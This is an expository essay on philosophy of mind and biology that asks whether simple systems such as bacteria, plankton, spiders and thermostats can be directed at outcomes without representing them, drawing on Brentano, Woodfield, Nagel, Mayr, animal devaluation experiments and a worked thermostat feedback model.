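# Goals without aboutness: what it means for a simple system to be directed at an outcome

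## What is the difference between being directed at something and being about something?

In everyday speech, a goal is something a person has in mind and tries to bring about. Biologists, engineers and philosophers also use the word for an outcome that a process or system tends to reach or keep, and they apply it to embryos, cells and machines that very probably have nothing in mind. This wider use raises a question for philosophy of mind and theoretical biology: can a system be directed at an outcome if it has no thought or other inner state about that outcome?

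A woman planning a trip to Lisbon compares trains, books a room, and changes her route when a strike closes the line. A hungry rat in a laboratory cage presses a lever that delivers food. A bacterium swims through water in which sugar is more concentrated on one side, and it mostly ends up on that side. A thermostat keeps a room at about 20 degrees by switching a heater on and off. All four seem to be directed at an outcome. The woman also has thoughts about Lisbon. Experiments have to test whether the rat has anything similar about food. Biologists disagree about whether the bacterium does, and few people would claim that the thermostat does.

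All four cases seem to share a tendency to reach or keep an outcome, which we can call "towardness." The woman's thoughts have a second property that the thermostat seems to lack, which philosophers call intentionality or aboutness.

### Intentionality and its marks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality as the power of minds and mental states to be about, represent or stand for things, properties and states of affairs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives examples. A belief that it is raining is about today's weather, a wish that a mosquito would go away is about the mosquito, and a regret is about something in the past. Words, paintings and signposts are also about things, but on the usual view they get their aboutness from minds. A sound, for example, is a word only because speakers mean something by it. The figure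 20 on a thermostat's dial likewise stands for a temperature because people read it that way, and the device would work just as well if the printing wore off.

A representation is an inner state that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect about it. It need not be conscious. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) says it is widely accepted in cognitive science that organisms and their subsystems contain "sub-personal" representations, which belong to parts of the organism rather than to its conscious life. Whether a rat represents food is therefore a separate question from whether it is conscious of anything.

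The modern discussion begins with the philosopher Franz Brentano, who tried to distinguish mental from physical phenomena in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He proposed that every mental phenomenon has an object: in judgement a person affirms or denies something, in love she loves something, and in desire she desires something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds three theses in the passage: mental states are directed at things other than themselves; the objects of these states have what Brentano called "intentional inexistence"; and all mental states, and only mental states, are directed in this way. Scholars still argue over whether "inexistence" meant existing in the mind, not existing, or both. If only mental states are directed at objects in Brentano's sense, and being directed at an outcome is the same as being directed at an object in that sense, then a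 bacterium or a thermostat either has a mind or has no goal.

Whether it is the same thing depends on what goes with Brentano's kind of directedness. Philosophers usually give three marks of it.

**The object need not exist.** Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists, but she could love or admire someone who never lived, as readers admire Sherlock Holmes. Brentano found this puzzling. In a 1911 appendix, he pointed out that ordinary relations require both things to exist, as when one thing is larger than another, whereas thinking of something requires only the thinker to exist. He concluded that it might be better to call thinking "quasi-relational".

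**The state can be wrong.** Many people believe that tomatoes are vegetables and not fruit. Their belief is mistaken, but it is still about tomatoes. Smoke, by contrast, is a natural sign of fire. On the standard treatment, it carries that information only because there is no smoke without fire, so it cannot be a false report. Anyone can give a false report with the word "fire" by shouting it in a theatre that is not burning.

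**The state presents its object under one description and not another.** Hesperus and Phosphorus are two names for Venus, so if Hesperus is shining, Phosphorus is too. Ava sees a bright planet and believes that Hesperus is shining, but she does not believe that Phosphorus is shining, because she takes Phosphorus to be some other planet. Gottlob Frege, the logician who made the puzzle famous, explained it by separating what a name refers to from its "sense", the way it presents that thing.

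In 1957 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm turned marks like these into tests for sentences. He proposed that a sentence reports something intentional if it leaves open whether the thing named exists, if replacing a name with another name for the same thing can make the sentence go from true to false, or if it leaves open whether its embedded "that" clause is true. "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" passes these tests.

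The tests help identify aboutness but do not define it well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes on to show. Knowledge is surely about things, yet it cannot be wrong in the way that belief can, because nobody can know that Cicero denounced Catiline unless he did. Knowledge does keep the mark of description, since Tom may know this of Cicero and not of Tully, who was the same man. Sentences about laws of nature also resist the swapping of terms that apply to the same things, though a law of nature is not about anything in Brentano's sense. Even a compass shows a trace of the third mark. Its needle indicates the North Pole, where polar bears live, but it does not indicate where polar bears live, because no law ties the bears to the pole. The resemblance to thought is limited. A law does tie electric current to a difference in voltage, so a meter that indicates one indicates the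 other, but a person can know that a current is flowing without ever having heard of voltage. Finding one of these marks in a simple device is therefore not enough to show that the device has thoughts.

### How one word came to cover both

Philosophers explain intentionality as "directedness", which causes confusion because the word also naturally describes what a homing pigeon has. The Latin is ambiguous too. The root is *tendere*, to stretch, and Sajama and Kamppinen trace *intendere* to archery, where it seems to have meant drawing a bow or directing it at a target. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* glosses the verb as being directed towards "some goal or thing", which covers both senses. Medieval philosophers used *intentio* for the directedness of both the will and the mind, and the term was later narrowed to cognition. The English word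 "intention" still refers to what a person means to do, but this is different from intentionality. An intention is one particular mental state with a special part in producing action, while beliefs, fears and memories all have intentionality.

The image of the bow conflates two things that happen to occur together in archery. The archer has the target in mind, while the arrow, once loosed, merely travels towards it.

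Moran (2013), in *Intentionality*, points out that Brentano's famous passage uses two formulas, direction towards an object (*Richtung auf ein Objekt*) and relation to a content (*Beziehung auf einen Inhalt*), without ever clearly distinguishing them. Several recent philosophers have tried to separate the two. Steiner (2019), in *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality*, uses different terms for a state's being directed at an object and its having content. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, hold that the most basic forms of intentionality have no representational content, and that Brentano's formula encourages people to think otherwise. David Oderberg, in *Finality revived* (2017), discusses the claim that purely physical powers also show Brentano's hallmarks, and treats mental and physical directedness as two kinds of finality, or action for an end.

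These proposals make it more credible that directedness and content are separable. But that distinction is not quite the one that matters for goals, because a state could be directed at an object, with or without content, and still not tend to bring anything about.

The two properties are hardest to tell apart in desire. The philosopher John Searle, whose view Moran summarises, sorts mental states by their "direction of fit". Perceptions, like assertions, are supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. If the woman believes that trains run on Sunday and they do not, her belief is at fault. If she wants to be in Lisbon and is stuck in Madrid, her desire is unsatisfied rather than false. A desire is about an outcome and, when it moves someone to act, also helps to bring her closer to it. A thermostat with a broken heater also falls short of an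 outcome, but this does not show that it has an unsatisfied desire, because a system can fall short of an outcome even if nothing inside it stands for that outcome.

### What a goal requires, and what aboutness requires

A goal in the generalised sense is an outcome towards which a system is directed, whether or not the system represents it. A goal in the narrower, strict sense is an outcome that an agent represents and acts to bring about because it represents it. The trip to Lisbon is a goal in both senses. Okasha recounts that Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), looked for a generalised account of goal-directedness that would apply equally to human agents, organisms that cannot form intentions and inanimate systems.

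| | Aboutness | A goal in the generalised sense |
|---|---|---|
| What has it | A state, such as a belief or a desire | A process, a behaviour or a whole system |
| What it needs | Something the state is about, presented in a certain way | An outcome that the system tends to reach or keep, even from different starting points or after disturbances |
| Representation | Needed | Not needed |
| An outcome to bring about | Not needed | Needed |
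| How it can go wrong | The state is false or inaccurate or, if it is a desire, unsatisfied | The system falls short of the outcome |

Experiments on rats test for goal-directedness in the strict sense. Okasha describes two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for telling goal-directed action from habit. The first is that the action depends on the value of the outcome. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make that food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit; if it stops, it was pressing because it wanted the food. The second is that the animal can learn about cause and effect, so that it can adjust if the experimenter makes the food depend on a different action. Dickinson argued that rats meet both criteria. Okasha thinks the second is too strict, since an animal might act from states much like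 beliefs and desires without being able to work out what would happen if it did something else. That seems right, and it means that failing the causal test would not settle whether an animal represents its goal.

The generalised sense requires none of this testing. An insect flying towards a light is a standard example of mere instinct in the literature on animal minds, but Okasha notes that the biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel would both have classed its flight as goal-directed. The two camps may not disagree about the insect, because they use "goal-directed" to mean different things.

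Once the senses are separated, it is fairly easy to find aboutness without towardness. Suppose the woman remembers that it rained on her last visit to Lisbon. Her memory is about that visit. It can be wrong, and it presents the visit in one way and not another, but it does not tend to bring anything about. A memory aims at accuracy only in the sense of mind-to-world fit. People judge it by whether it is accurate, but a state can be subject to a standard without doing anything to meet it. If she checks an old diary, she has the goal of getting the facts right. That goal is about her own beliefs, while the memory is still about the visit, which is already over.

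The thermostat is the obvious candidate for towardness without aboutness. It holds the room near 20 degrees through cold nights and open windows, and it seems to do so without thinking of anything, though some philosophers attribute beliefs even to simple devices. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and Moran observes that it lets us credit thermostats with beliefs of a limited kind. But Dennett offers the stance as a tool for prediction that one may drop when it stops working. Its success with a thermostat does not show that something in the device stands for 20 degrees and could be mistaken about it.

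The bacterium is a harder case. Mayr counted a bacterium's swimming towards oxygen as a process with a goal, and swimming towards sugar would count too. Some researchers go further, and the biologist Dennis Bray has suggested that single cells have "knowledge" of their surroundings. Okasha does not dismiss such arguments outright but doubts whether the states in question are really mental representations. The generalised notion requires only that the bacterium tend towards the sugar, so it can have that goal whether or not it has knowledge of its surroundings.

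### Goal and function

Goals also differ from functions. A function is what a part or trait is for. The heart's function is to pump blood and, on what most philosophers of biology call the standard account, this is because natural selection kept hearts for that effect. A heart can fail at its function, so it has something that looks like a standard of correctness. Yet neither a heart nor a stomach is about anything, to use the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example. Some traits also have functions without having goals. Okasha remarks that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Antlers do not do anything, and only a process, a behaviour or a whole system can have a goal. When an animal's behaviour has a goal, the animal usually has that goal too. For example, if the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place, that is also the swallow's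 goal in flying south.

When a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two often look identical. "The goal of the bird's dance is to attract mates" means nearly the same as "the function of the bird's dance is to attract mates." In a 1973 paper, the philosopher Larry Wright described a case in which they differ. Freshwater plankton change their depth over the course of the day. Wright said the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them roughly constant, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Experiments with artificial lights can establish the goal because they separate the light from whatever usually accompanies it, and the behaviour turns out to follow the light.

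Okasha points out that Wright had the biology partly wrong. Light is indeed the main cue, but oxygen is unlikely to be the benefit; the leading hypothesis is that the animals are avoiding predators. Research on zooplankton, the animal part of the plankton, fits this correction. *Animal behavior is central in shaping the realized diel light niche* reports that zooplankton commonly stay below the depth at which light reaches a certain threshold, respond quickly even to passing clouds, and go down by day to escape predators. *High-resolution in situ imaging reveals size-specific moonlight responses in zooplankton diel vertical migration* (2026) says that they also escape harmful ultraviolet radiation, but cautions that food availability and other conditions shape the migration too.

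Okasha also limits the conclusion Wright draws. Wright held that a behaviour's function may be either something that normally accompanies the goal or something that follows from it. In the second case, the behaviour brings about the goal, and the goal brings about a further effect that helps the animal survive. Reaching the goal therefore helps the animal survive too, so a biologist could call the goal itself the function. The choice between calling the goal or its further effect the function is partly a matter of convention. The goal and the function have to be different only when the benefit accompanies the goal without resulting from it.

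By that standard, the corrected example works less well than the original. Okasha treats safety from predators as merely accompanying dim light, but these predators hunt by sight, so dim light plausibly hides the plankton from them. Safety would then be a result of reaching the goal. Ultraviolet radiation suits Wright's purpose better. If the animals steer by visible light but ultraviolet does the damage, a lamp that emits no ultraviolet would still send them down, even though there would be no ultraviolet to escape.

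## How does the idea of a goal stretch from deliberate agents to simple systems?

A woman travelling to Lisbon clearly has a goal, and we can explain her journey by saying that she wants to be there. A tadpole growing into a frog doesn't obviously want anything, and neither does a thermostat, so anyone who says they have goals needs to explain what they have in common with her.

In 1977 Ernest Nagel sorted the existing answers into three views, which Okasha reviews. On what Nagel called the intentional view, a goal is primarily something an agent has in mind, and other things have goals only so far as they resemble such an agent. On the program view, a process has a goal if an evolved program inside the organism guides the process to an endpoint. On the system-property view, which Nagel himself defended, a system has a goal because of how its parts are organised, which lets it reach the same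 outcome by different routes and despite disturbances.

All three views can answer the old worry that goals require the future to act on the present. The woman arrives in Lisbon after she sets out, so her arrival cannot cause her to set out, but her intention can because it exists before the journey. An organism's program likewise exists before the process it guides, and a system already has its organisation before a disturbance occurs. The views differ in which cases they handle easily, and each has trouble with either deliberate agents or simple systems.

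### Wanting, and states that resemble wanting

Nagel objected that the intentional view makes no sense of goals in organisms without beliefs or intentions, in parts of organisms, or in machines. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield had an answer to this in *Teleology* (1976), where he set out to give a single account of the purposes, goals and functions that people ascribe to humans, animals and machines.

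According to the review of the book by Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira, he started from sentences such as "The man ran to catch the train." He assumed that some of these sentences are literally true and looked for the conditions that make them true.

Woodfield first tried to define an animal's goal without mentioning anything inside the animal. On this theory, a goal is an action, such as eating or storing food, that the animal's behaviour arrives at by various routes and that does the animal good. He gave the theory up because of an imaginary calf with a genetic abnormality that makes it suck the tip of the cow's tail instead of her teats. Sucking the tail does the calf no good, yet it seems to be the calf's goal. If we can make sense of this example, even if no such calf exists, then benefiting the animal is not part of what a goal is.

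He then returned to what he regarded as the traditional theory, on which goals depend on desires and beliefs. Suppose Peter took an antibiotic in order to cure his flu. In the simple version of the analysis, this means that he took it because he wanted to cure his flu and believed that an antibiotic would help. (Antibiotics do nothing against influenza, which makes the example more useful. The sentence can be true of Peter because it depends on what he believed and not on what works.) The full version has more steps:

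1. Peter wants to cure his flu and believes that taking an antibiotic will help.
2. This desire and belief start and sustain a further desire, to take an antibiotic.
3. The further desire combines with a belief that now is the right moment.
4. Together they produce an inner state that controls his taking of the antibiotic.

Woodfield added the later steps to deal with counterexamples to the simple version, such as the familiar cases in which a desire causes the right result by accident. Suppose a man wants to wake his brother and believes a loud noise would do it. The thought makes him so nervous that he drops a tray, and the crash wakes the brother. His desire and belief caused him to drop the tray, but he did not drop it in order to wake anyone. The full analysis excludes this case because he never formed a desire to drop the tray and no inner state controlled the drop.

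A literal reading of the analysis would deny goals to plants, simple animals and all machines. Woodfield avoided this by allowing that inner states analogous to desires and beliefs can also produce goal-directed behaviour. Nagel described the result as a core concept of goal-directedness, which involves wanting to achieve something, and a broader concept, which covers any process that comes from an inner state suitably analogous to wanting. In this broader sense, a bacterium would have the goal of reaching sugar if some state inside it played roughly the same role in its swimming as wanting plays in the woman's journey.

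Whether a simple system has a goal then depends on how close the analogy has to be. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues accept Woodfield's analysis of human action but complain that he says little about what desires and beliefs are, and that these notions may be as problematic as the notion of a goal. This gap matters more for simple systems. We can recognise Peter's desire without a theory of desire, but to tell whether a chemical state in a cell is enough like a desire, we need to know which features the two must share.

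Nagel's counterexample was a tadpole developing into a frog, which he considered clearly goal-directed. If Woodfield is right, something inside the tadpole must lead to the adult form and resemble a desire for it. The most likely candidate is some complex part of the tadpole's genetic material. Nagel saw no useful sense in which genes resemble a desire or a belief, and Okasha thinks this objection is strong.

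The analogy seems weak because a desire works together with beliefs about means. If Peter had believed that lemon tea would work, the same desire would have led him to drink it. The effects of genes also vary with circumstances, but nothing in the tadpole seems to select a step in its growth on the grounds that the step leads to a frog. If we loosened the analogy to include any inner cause of a regular outcome, the spring in a clock would also resemble a desire. Woodfield could instead deny that the tadpole's growth has a goal. That is more defensible than it sounds, because Nagel assumed that such growth is goal-directed without arguing for it.

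Woodfield was willing to say that a thermostat has no goal. Engineers had proposed that goal-directed behaviour is just behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which a device measures how far it is from some state and acts to reduce the difference. He replied that feedback explains how a system can be controlled so that it achieves a purpose, but not what it is to have one. If it sounds natural to say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room warm, this is partly because we carelessly transfer the builder's purpose to the device.

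At the end of the book he tried to bring goals and functions together by treating the desire for something as a belief that it is good. On this view, things happen because they lead to something good, or because someone believes they do. Hearts beat because circulating the blood is good for the animal, and Peter takes his pill because he believes that a cure would be good. The reviewers find this forced. A smoker can want a cigarette without believing that it is good for him, so "good" has to mean little more than "wanted" in Peter's case, while in the heart's case it means helpful for survival or reproduction. The proposal also makes it harder to extend the idea of a goal to simple systems, since a state analogous to believing that something is good would be even harder to find in a tadpole than a state analogous to wanting it.

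### Mayr and the word "teleonomy"

Biologists also wanted to talk about goals without implying desires. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh observed that they had become so wary of purposes that they would say a turtle "came ashore and laid its eggs" rather than "came ashore to lay its eggs". He coined the word "teleonomic" for systems directed at an end, so that biologists could use the second description without implying that the future eggs caused the turtle to come ashore. The word also separated the goals of organisms from the discredited idea that evolution itself follows a plan.

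Writers who took up the term defined it differently. Tugby, in *Teleology*, a 2024 book that shares Woodfield's title, notes that the term was popular among theorists of feedback and control, who used it to signal that they were not assuming irreducible purposes. Ernst Mayr, whose position Nagel had in mind when he described the program view, held that an evolved program guides a teleonomic process to an endpoint that stops it. The making of egg and sperm cells ends when the organism has produced cells with a single set of chromosomes, and a salmon's homing ends when it reaches the stream where it hatched. Mayr contrasted these with "teleomatic" processes, which run to an end automatically under physical law, as when a stone falls to the ground.

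Mayr reserved the term "purposive behaviour" for actions that have a goal in the strict sense, which he thought were common in mammals and birds as well as in humans. He nevertheless called both purposive behaviour, such as the woman's journey, and teleonomic behaviour, such as the tadpole's growth, goal-directed.

It is less clear that the program view explains why both deserve the name. Nagel pointed out that some programmed responses, such as the knee jerk, do not seem to be directed at any goal. He added that if Mayr excluded automatic processes consistently, Mayr would have to exclude the workings of a clock, which he wanted to include. Nagel's main objection was that nobody can observe an organism's program, so our judgements about the organism's goal must rest on something else. Okasha reasonably rejects this objection, because how we find out that a process has a goal need not be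 what gives it one. Similarly, the rash by which doctors usually recognise measles is not the infection itself.

Okasha finds a more serious problem with human goals. The woman's journey counts as goal-directed because she wants to be in Lisbon, but Mayr cannot easily say this, since nothing about Lisbon is in her genes. Mayr allowed for "open" programs, which learning can modify, and thought most complex animal behaviour comes from them. Nagel found the notion obscure. If an open program can include whatever the woman has read about Lisbon, it is hard to see how it differs from whatever happens to be guiding her.

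Nagel's system-property view also fits organs better than people. His own example was how the body keeps the water content of blood at about 90 per cent. Tugby points out that a researcher can test for this kind of organisation by putting a system in different situations and watching whether it adjusts, without knowing how it works inside. People often fail such tests because they take up a goal, run into difficulty and lose interest. Okasha concludes that deliberate human action counts as goal-directed because of the mental representation behind it, whether or not it closely resembles the regulation of blood.

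Nagel could reply that a person who loses interest no longer has the goal, and that she adjusted to obstacles while she had it. This is fair, but it requires a way to tell when she stopped having the goal. In her case, the obvious way is to ask whether she still wants to go.

### Testing for the strict sense

One of Dickinson's criteria for a goal in the strict sense was that the action depends on the value of its outcome. Psychologists test for this with a procedure called outcome devaluation.

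Christopher Adams and Dickinson published an influential version in 1981. Hungry rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received a second kind for free, whatever they did. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food, and others an aversion to the free food, by repeatedly pairing that food with an injection that made them ill. Finally, they put the rats back with the lever, which now delivered nothing. The rats averse to the earned food pressed less than those averse to the free food.

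Every rat in the comparison had been ill and had developed an aversion to one food, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. The rats also could not have been discovering during the final test that pressing the lever now brought them something nasty, because it delivered no food in that test. They had learned in one situation that the lever produced a certain food, and in another that this food was bad, and they acted on the combination. It is hard to see how they could do this unless some state inside them carried information about which food the lever produced.

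In 1982 Adams had some rats make 100 rewarded lever presses before the devaluation and others make 500. After 100 presses, rats with an aversion to the food pressed less. After 500, the aversion made no detectable difference to their pressing, although they had come to dislike the food just as the others had. Practice had apparently turned a goal-directed action into a habit. On the strict notion, then, whether a rat has a goal when it presses a lever for food may depend on how much training it has had.

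Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, sees a sign of purpose in a later experiment by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, although the result at first seems to point the other way. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar solution, and the experimenters then make it ill so that it becomes averse to the solution. They keep it away from sugar until they return it to the lever. At first it presses as vigorously as a rat that likes sugar, but when some solution arrives, it avoids the solution and then stops pressing. Butterfill argues that if the rat were merely responding to associations, its aversion should have held it back from the start, whereas a rat that has not yet discovered its aversion may press because it still wants the sugar.

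So continuing to press after the illness counts as habit in one experiment and as purpose in the other, probably because the rats differed in what they had been able to find out. Adams and Dickinson paired food with illness several times, so their rats had the food again after first being ill. The rat with the sugar solution did not get to try it again. An animal that keeps pressing after learning that it dislikes the food is acting from habit, but until it learns this, it may well be pursuing something it wants.

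But the sugar experiment as Butterfill describes it does not rule out habit. A rat acting from habit would also keep pressing at first, and getting sugar it now finds unpleasant might then suppress the habit, as a punishment would. Butterfill says that he has simplified the procedure and left out its controls. The relevant control lets the rat taste the sugar again somewhere else, then tests it at a lever that delivers nothing. If the rat presses less, punishment at the lever cannot be the reason.

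Cognitive scientists still rely on this reasoning. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat devaluation as a way of telling goals from habits, and they mention the amount of training as part of the test. In their example, a thirsty rat has learned where to find water in a maze, and experimenters then move the water. If the rat, after minimal training, stops going to the old place, researchers take this as evidence that it represents a goal. But moving the water changes what the rat's route leads to, not the value of water, so the example has more to do with Dickinson's requirement about cause and effect.

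### Behaviour that looks planned

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to separate what an animal wants from what it usually does. Carolyn Ristau studied piping plovers, which pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near their young. The birds adjust the display closely to the predator's position and movement, and Ristau argued that the best explanation is that they want to lead the predator away. Nicola Clayton, Nathan Emery and Dickinson made a similar case for scrub jays, which put off hiding food while other birds are watching and prefer hiding places the others cannot see.

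These arguments have some force, but they rely on there being no simpler explanation, and one can be easy to miss. Okasha takes an example from the psychologist Louise Barrett, the jumping spider *Portia*, which hunts by making detours. It appears to scan the terrain before it sets off, and it often has to lose sight of its prey to get round an obstacle. On Barrett's account, experiments showed that the spider was following a rule of thumb, though an observer would naturally say that it had chosen a route. At each moment, whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision determines which way it moves, and where it hunts, this rule takes it along the most direct path to the prey.

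The evidence on *Portia* is more mixed than that account suggests. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson reported that *Portia* and related spiders, after seeing prey from the top of a tower, tended to choose the walkway that led to it even when they could no longer see it. This suggests that the spiders keep some information about where the prey is. But a detour alone does not show this, because a simple rule can produce one when the surroundings are regular enough. Okasha doubts that researchers will ever have a fully explicit behavioural test for mental representation. Flexibility, novelty and learning are all evidence of representation, but how much weight to give them is a matter of judgement.

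The spider has a goal in the generalised sense on either account, because it tends to reach its prey from different places and around different obstacles. The experiments are evidence about how it does so.

### From the woman to the thermostat

We can now arrange the cases by how much of the woman's way of having a goal each of them keeps.

The woman represents being in Lisbon, and that representation guides what she does. She is also aware of her reasons and could give them if asked. Abel and Ho also emphasise that goals can combine with each other and with new knowledge. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury will build up her distances gradually, and if she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch.

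Combining two goals is different from mixing two patterns of behaviour. Abel and Ho imagine a rat with one goal of getting a big cheese and a small blue one, and another of getting the big cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averages the best routes for each goal, it might go straight to the big cheese and past both small ones. If it instead combines the goals before planning a route, it collects all three. Abel and Ho do not include this ability in a definition of goals, but it gives some idea of what an agent can do with a represented goal.

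An agent that represents a goal also represents it under a particular description. Abel and Ho observe that eating out less and cooking at home more can amount to nearly the same behaviour, but that the second is easier to plan from because one can start by thinking of a dish.

The first step from deliberate agents toward simple systems is to drop the requirement that agents be aware of their reasons. Butterfill describes people who see that the last bus is about to leave and start running. They may not know whether they are running to reach the stop in time or in the hope that the driver will see them and wait. They clearly have a purpose, but they are not aware of their reasons as reasons. Such awareness can still affect what a person does, which Butterfill supports with an example of irrationality. Tom overtakes recklessly to impress Ayesha, although he knows that bad driving will not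 impress her. He is acting against his own view of what his purpose requires, which only someone with such a view can do.

Butterfill puts the rat at the lever in the same class as the people running for the bus. The rat acts on information about how to get something it wants, and very probably never considers whether it has good reason to. It may also be unable to combine goals as freely as the marathon runner does. The devaluation experiments show that it can combine what it knows about a lever with what it learns about a food, but not that it can combine goals this freely.

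With enough practice, an agent stops choosing an action for its outcome. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, distinguishes actions driven by goals from actions that only come with an expectation. In a goal-driven action, the agent compares the goal with the world and, if they differ, looks for something to do about it. In the other kind, a situation triggers both an action and an expectation of its result, and the action becomes more likely in future if the expectation is met. For example, a driver brakes expecting the car to slow down, without having made that a goal. Castelfranchi calls such expectations "proto-goals".

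The same behaviour can change from deliberate to automatic and back. A learner driver decides to stop at a red light, and years later she stops without deciding. If an ambulance then comes up behind her with its siren on, she has to decide again. The rats that pressed 500 times may have been acting on an expectation of food, or they may no longer have had one. A devaluation test cannot easily distinguish these cases, because in both the sight of the lever sets off the pressing.

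If Barrett's account of *Portia* is right, the spider's detour does not involve even an expectation. The spider responds to the lines in front of it, and the rule it follows would not be mistaken if the prey had already left. The same would be true of a bacterium that responds only to the sugar around it. Castelfranchi would not say that either has a goal, because he keeps that word for objectives that an agent mentally represents. He uses "function" for an effect that makes a behaviour recur without the agent representing it. On the generalised notion, the spider and the bacterium still have goals.

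The tadpole's growth stretches the idea of a goal further, because it is a process inside the animal and its outcome is the animal's own adult form. The tadpole does not grow by perceiving its surroundings and moving through them.

The thermostat is not alive and did not evolve by natural selection, although the people who make it did. But in one respect it resembles the woman more than *Portia* does on Barrett's account. It compares the room's temperature with a setting and switches the heater on when the room is too cold. Castelfranchi describes the same order of events in goal-driven action, using a model he took from the theory of control systems, which include thermostats. The spider's rule involves no comparison between how things are and how they are to be.

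## How can a system aim at an outcome without representing it?

A thermostat needs only a few simple parts to respond to the difference between the room's temperature and its setting. In an old-fashioned model, a strip of two metals bends as the air cools, because the metals shrink by different amounts. When the strip bends far enough, it closes a switch that turns on the heater. As the room warms, the strip bends back and opens the switch. Turning the dial changes how far the strip has to bend. We can describe all of this in terms of heat and metal, and calculate how closely the room will stay to 20 degrees.

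### A heated room

Suppose that the heater warms the room by 3 degrees an hour when it is on. The room also loses heat, and each hour it cools by a tenth of the difference between its own temperature and the temperature outside. If T is the room's temperature, then in degrees an hour:

rate of change of T = 3u − 0.1 × (T − outside temperature)

Here u is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

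When it is 5 degrees outside, a room at 20 loses 1.5 degrees an hour. The heater adds 3 degrees an hour, so it has to run half the time. Thermostats usually switch the heater on and off at slightly different temperatures. If this one switches it on at 19.5 and off at 20.5, the heater will alternate between about 40 minutes on and 40 minutes off.

Overnight the temperature outside falls to minus 5. The room now loses 2.5 degrees an hour when the heater is off, and the heater has to run 83% of the time. No part of the device works out that figure, and the thermostat has no sensor outdoors. The room cools faster when the heater is off, taking 24 minutes to fall from 20.5 to 19.5, and warms more slowly when it is on, taking two hours to climb back. The heater runs longer because the strip takes longer to bend far enough to open the switch.

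When it is minus 15 outside, a room at 20 would lose 3.5 degrees an hour, but the heater can add only 3. The heater therefore runs all the time, and the room settles at 15, where it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it. This heater can hold the room at 20 only when it is minus 10 or warmer outside.

If we replace the thermostat with a heater fixed at half power, it always adds 1.5 degrees an hour. The room will settle 15 degrees above the outside temperature, whatever that is.

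| Outside | Heater's running time with a thermostat | Room with a thermostat | Room with a heater fixed at half power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 25 | 40 |
| 5 | 50% | about 20 | 20 |
| −5 | 83% | about 20 | 10 |
| −15 | 100% | 15 | 0 |

When it is 5 degrees outside, the two rooms are at almost the same temperature, so a visitor with a thermometer could not easily tell which one has the thermostat. Suppose someone opens a window in each room and shuts it once the room has cooled to 17. The thermostat brings its room back to 20 in a little under two hours. The other room also warms towards 20, because a cooler room loses less heat, but after two hours it has only reached about 17.5. Since both rooms tend to return to an earlier temperature, that tendency is not enough to identify the one with the thermostat. We have to wait for the weather to change, because only the room with the thermostat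 will then stay near 20.

### Negative feedback

In the room with the thermostat, the heater affects the temperature and the temperature affects the heater. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) bases a general account of purpose on loops of this kind. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the essay to a wartime project in which Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the behaviour of systems that reduce the gap between how things are and some other state.

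The essay treats an object from the outside, in terms of what affects it and what it does in response. Behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object comes to stand in a definite relation to some other object or event. The three authors admitted that "can interpret" is vague, and they gave examples to show that not all behaviour qualifies. A roulette wheel is designed to move without purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it is not moving towards any final condition. A gun can also serve a purpose, but nothing in its mechanism aims it at a target, and its owner can fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target, however, is purposeful in its own right.

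The torpedo, unlike the gun, has negative feedback, which means that its distance from the goal, or "margin of error", controls what it does next. Positive feedback does the opposite and adds to the original signal, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds into a howl.

Some of Rosenblueth and colleagues' own examples fit this account awkwardly. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for signals from its eyes to reach its muscles in time to correct the movement. They called the strike purposeful but not "teleological", a word they reserved for feedback-controlled behaviour. Yet they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The most charitable reading is that the snake needs a signal from the frog to aim, but not another once it has started to move.

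Feedback can also make a system miss. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, turn back too strongly, and overshoot again by more. The essay compares this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. The patient presumably has the drink in mind throughout, but he lacks good control over the movement. So feedback does not compete with representation as an explanation of goals, because a person can use feedback to carry out an intention even though a torpedo can use it without having one.

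"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" treats some kinds of feedback as more sophisticated than others. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, and the paper reports no evidence that it anticipates where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be. The case that a system represents something is stronger if it predicts than if it only follows, but the paper counts the amoeba's behaviour as purposeful even without prediction.

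### Plasticity and persistence

Philosophers and biologists then looked for a description that would fit any goal-directed system, whatever its mechanism. Tugby attributes the two main concepts, plasticity and persistence, to work in the 1940s and 1950s by E. S. Russell, Sommerhoff and Richard Braithwaite, and to later work by Nagel.

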